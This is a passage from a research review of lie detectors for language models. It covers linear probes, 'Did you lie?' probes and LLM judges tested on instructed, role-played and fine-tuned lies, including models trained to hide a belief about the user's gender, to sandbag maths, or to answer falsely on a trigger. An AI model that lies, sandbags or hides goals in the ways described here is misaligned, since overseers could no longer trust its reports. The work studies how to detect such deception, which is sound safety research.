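logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)], where logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q))

As an invented example, suppose α = 0, β = 4 and z = 0.6. If the instructions are to act whenever the probability exceeds one third, the predicted chance of acting is about 99%, but it falls to about 6% if the threshold is three quarters.

For the most capable models, z inferred from some answers ranked the other answers correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons, and the predictions remained accurate for kinds of instruction left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable. The stronger models' results challenge Herrmann and Levinstein's view that behaviour provides too little evidence to identify a model's beliefs. Researchers could also test the second argument from 2023 by comparing a probe's probability with the degree of belief that the model's decisions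 imply.

These decisions are still text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a purely conversational model has no clear line between acting and speaking, so when it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement reflects its belief. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred beliefs change as it reasons through a problem, so a probe applied before the reasoning may measure something different from what guides the final answer.

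## Can probes of this kind catch a model that lies?

Probes catch many of the lies that researchers instruct a model to tell, but they often fail on lies that researchers train it to tell. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies and from 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so guessing would score 0.5.

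### Why lies are harder to label than falsehoods

Testing a lie detector takes the statements and correct labels needed to test a truth probe, plus evidence that the model held the opposite view when it made the statement. Researchers usually count an answer as a lie, as the MASK benchmark does, if it contradicts the model's answer when asked neutrally.

That inference can fail, because the prompt may have changed what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a test in which the system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen and stopped only when given convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. The researchers think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its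 identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

A model can also make a false statement by reflex. The DeepMind researchers contrast an opossum, which plays dead whenever it feels threatened, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Only the bluff resembles the strategic deception that people fear from advanced AI. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

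| Kind of lie | Example | Why it may not be a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | An instruction tells the model to answer every question wrongly | The model may only be following instructions |
| Role-played | The model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president | The model may treat the scene as fiction or adopt the character's beliefs |
| Trained | Fine-tuning teaches a model to deny a habit that it has | The model may have learned a fixed response, or may not know about the habit |

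The agent comes from MASK. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that prompt by describing its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the DeepMind researchers asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

### A model told to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied prompted lying in the 70B chat version of Llama 2. They took Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and kept only those that the 7B version judged correctly with a probability above 0.85, so the larger model very likely knew the answers. They then asked the 70B model whether each sentence was true or false, with a system prompt telling it either to be honest or to lie. Accuracy was as high as 95% with the honest prompts and often below 5% with the best lying prompts. Accuracy that far below 50% means the model worked out the truth and then reversed it.

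The researchers had to take some care to get the model to lie consistently. When told to lie about a true sentence, it answered "False!" at once, but for a false sentence it often started with filler such as "That's simple!" If they looked only at the first token, the model seemed to favour "False" whatever the sentence. They fixed this by writing the start of the reply for it, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". The same prompts worked poorly on the 7B and 13B models.

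Campbell and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head to predict whether a sentence was true, using one kind of prompt for training and the other for testing. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes still worked under the other prompt, with accuracy reaching about 90%. After about layer 23, accuracy fell as low as 10%, which means the worst probes got about nine in ten sentences backwards.

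The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the sentence is true and then reverses the result around layers 19 to 23. The late probes may instead be detecting the word the model is about to write, which is "True" for a true sentence under an honest prompt and "False" under a prompt to lie. Either way, the instruction to lie had not reversed the truth signal in the earlier layers. A lie detector could compare that signal with the model's answer.

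They also tested which parts of the model produce the lies when it is instructed to lie. They saved the attention heads' outputs from an honest run and inserted them into a lying run at the last 25 tokens. Replacing the outputs in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Using 50 science sentences, they found that only 46 heads in these layers, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, affected the result. Replacing the outputs of just those heads raised accuracy to 83% on the full set of science sentences, but only to 72% on companies and 40% on inventions. This is good evidence about how one model lies when told to, but a model that lies without being told to may not use the same heads.

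### The 2025 probe for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe trained on simple facts could detect deception in richer scenarios. Their method is nearly the same as that of the 2023 honesty reader, except that they use logistic regression to distinguish statements that follow an honest instruction from the same statements after a dishonest one.

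The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the 2,000-probe study, explains that after "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet committed to "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction and not from whether the finished sentence is true. The probe scores each token of a new reply and averages the scores. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies, taken from the data used to train Alpaca.

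In one test scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Other scenarios involved role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging, a strong result for a probe trained on encyclopaedia-style facts.

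In the best-known result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what looks like an error in the published code. The code sets the threshold to flag 1% of individual tokens, rather than the 1% of replies that the method calls for.

A threshold that flags 1% of tokens can flag a different share of replies. Suppose that of 100 ordinary replies, 98 have 200 tokens each and low scores, and two have five tokens each and high scores. The high-scoring tokens are only 0.05% of the total, so the threshold falls below their scores and the detector flags both short replies, or 2% of all replies. The probe caught 96% of deceptive role-play replies with the original threshold and 73.2% with the corrected one. The error does not affect the AUROC.

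The probe also raised false alarms on some completely honest replies, and follow-up work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play, as Levy had found with the 2023 honesty reader. The method worked less well on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging.

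### Lies that look like honest answers

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, describe it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote themselves. Five come from ordinary models and cover direct instructions to deceive, the insider-trading scenario, a persuasion game, and two sets of questions on hazardous topics, which a model may answer wrongly or claim not to know. The other two come from fine-tuned models, one that denies knowing the user's gender and one that answers falsely when the prompt contains a trigger.

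Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were near chance on most datasets. They did worst on the set in which models claim not to know the answer to a hazardous question, where the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.12, far below chance.

Al Zami and colleagues show why this set is difficult. Of Llama's 139 lies in it, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A program that flags every denial, without using any activations, therefore has an AUROC of 0.916. They also trained a probe in the same way on layer 40 instead of layer 20. It ranked the lies above most of the honest replies in the set, with an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the lies because they all scored below the threshold set on ordinary replies.

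They compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," so a detector had to pick up whether the model knew the answer, not differences in wording. Llama was lying in 78 of these replies and telling the truth in 112. They built a direction for this from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

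The table gives the AUROC of this knowledge direction on identically worded or similar denials. The last column gives the score that 2.5% of 1,000 random directions exceeded.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Best 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The method worked on Llama and Mistral, barely on Qwen and not on Gemma, although the Gemma test included only 34 lies. Some random directions did surprisingly well because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so a direction can separate them by topic. Topic differences could also explain part of the knowledge direction's score.

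Directions built from role-play did not solve the problem. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and used the differences in activations as a detector. On two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, this detector generalized across datasets better than ordinary probes did. Al Zami and colleagues tested the idea on larger models and added characters who falsely deny knowing things. The direction built from these new characters flagged 88% of Llama's lies about what it knew, but also 95% of its honest denials.

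A wider set of characters gave an average AUROC of 0.899 over Llama's five datasets, compared with 0.778 for a standard probe at the same layer. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest replies, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The hazardous questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and if its answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer counts as lying. Cooney and colleagues had a model trained without the usual refusals check the key, and they estimate that about a third of WMDP's questions are mislabelled or ambiguous. In the dataset where models answer hazardous questions, the checking model disagreed with 34% of the labels on Llama's supposed lies and 13% of those on its honest replies.

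### True and false answers from the same character

von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 role-played answers. The characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For each question, a model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in character. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant normally says.

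In the first test, every true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt alone. In the second test, the researchers removed that clue by placing both answers after the character prompt. A third test checked whether probes detect obedience instead of truth. The model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one was in square brackets, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction.

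The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the more successful earlier probes and for a new one that the researchers designed.

| How the probe learned | Different prompts | Same character | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (the 2023 honesty reader) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (the 2025 recipe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
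| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts written as the assistant's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second and fourth probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer, which suggests that much of their earlier success came from the prompt. Both probes trained on true and false replies without contrasting instructions still performed well. But all six failed the bracket test, so none distinguished truth from following instructions.

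The new probe was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and on questions that the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly. Both the true and the false answers to those questions were labelled by their truth. This separated truth from obedience in the training data, so the probe's perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. The same-character test is better evidence because the probe was not trained on role-play. Its AUROC was at least 0.900 on Llama, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

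Removing known confounders may not be enough. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for confounders almost perfectly, yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers came from the same character. It must have been responding to something the researchers had not identified.

Whether a model lies when it answers as a flat-earther depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because a false answer can harm users whatever caused it. If the model takes on the character's beliefs while playing it, a probe that rates the answer as honest correctly detects the model's current belief, although it fails this test.

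### Lies trained into a model

The most worrying case is a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and conceals it without being told to. Nobody has a confirmed example from a highly capable model, so researchers fine-tune models to hide something. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models with public weights and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three families, the developers had checked only how the models behaved.

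Llama 3.3 70B, the usual starting point, also gave unreliable answers about itself. Before any fine-tuning, it answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and whether it had a goal it was not supposed to disclose.

The researchers therefore built 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they reply. One kind treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions, but only in English. To build each model, the team described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the replies, had GPT-5.5 edit them lightly, and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt.

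The researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 versions assumed the gender they had learned in 60% of such tasks, and the Qwen 3.6 versions did so in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

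For comparison, the team used 64 prompts that induced models to lie about trivia. Each model was tested on questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The detectors were the 2025 probe, a new probe that reads the activation at the model's answer to "Did you lie?", and a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. The team retrained each detector for every model, including the fine-tuned ones. The table shows medians.

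| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The 2025 probe still scored a trained lie higher than an honest reply about three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Part of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary replies.

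To find out whether the fine-tuning or the kind of lie caused the poor results, they produced the gender secret with a prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe did well again, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its earlier drop. The other two detectors stayed at chance, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether it comes from fine-tuning or a prompt.

A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. It read each model's reasoning and reply, without the system prompt, and judged whether the model had lied. But the researchers had discarded every reply whose reasoning did not show the hidden belief, so the judge could nearly always find the evidence in the text. When models write no reasoning, the judge has much less evidence. On prompted lies it scored only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Gemma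 3 27B.

This bias is hard to avoid because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires detecting the lie. A test can therefore contain only lies that some method has already exposed, and it would miss lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning or in other tasks.

### One detector or several

Training on more kinds of lie does not reliably produce a general detector. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a reply was a lie. These detectors are whole models, not probes, but they also generalized poorly. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model.

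Detectors transferred best between similar kinds of lies. One trained on cases where a model denied being able to handle text drawings also caught models that deliberately played chess badly. Both cases involve a false claim of inability. Training on factual lies did not help detect lies in role-play. Ying and colleagues' truth probes had also failed on answers that a model changed to please a user.

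Some of the responses labeled as lies may not have been lies. In one setting, the example questions had a star next to the correct answer. The model then picked a starred wrong answer and gave a plausible reason that never mentioned the star. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model isn't concealing anything. The labels were also unstable, as GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it reviewed candidate lies with full information.

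Natarajan and colleagues argue for using several targeted probes instead of one general detector. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe on each pair using Gemma 2 9B. The best single probe raised the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On MASK questions about facts the model knew, a probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the standard probe.

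The 0.797 is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each winning probe using the same data they scored it on. When they instead chose the best probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other, it was again the best in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial scenarios with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. This supports matching a probe to an expected threat, but doing so requires knowing in advance what kind of lie to look for.

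Cooney and colleagues trained a single probe using more varied instructions, but this did not help. Across their models, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original recipe. They tested only one general detector, so the result doesn't contradict the case for using several probes.

### What a modest detector can do

Prompted lies are easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Every detector's performance correlated positively with a standard index of model capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The 2025 probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.91 on the much more capable GLM-5.1. One explanation is that more capable models represent more clearly whether what they are saying is false. The trend comes entirely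 from prompted lies, so it may not hold for lies that models are trained to tell.

Larger models are also better at judging transcripts. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, given a simple prompt and no special training, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the lies they studied. In a 2026 lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest, the leading methods included asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript. A simple probe can still be competitive. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a standard probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions would have come fifth against the 30 published entries, with an average AUROC of 0.784 on the eight datasets they could use.

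Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that it can be one of several tools in an audit. They consider the strong hope far out of reach. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, and such a model would probably be harder to catch.

Take an invented detector that catches 40% of lies and flags 10% of honest replies, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the same as the "Did you lie?" probe on trained lies. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal and would lie about it. The model denies having the goal, and the detector does not flag the denial. The chance that the model has the goal is now

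(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 14%

A safety argument might need this figure to be below 5%, so the detector contributes little.

The same detector is more useful for deciding which answers to investigate. Suppose the auditor asks about 50 possible hidden behaviours and the model denies them all, but one denial is a lie. The detector flags about five of the denials, and there is a 40% chance that the lie is among them, compared with 10% if the auditor picked five at random.
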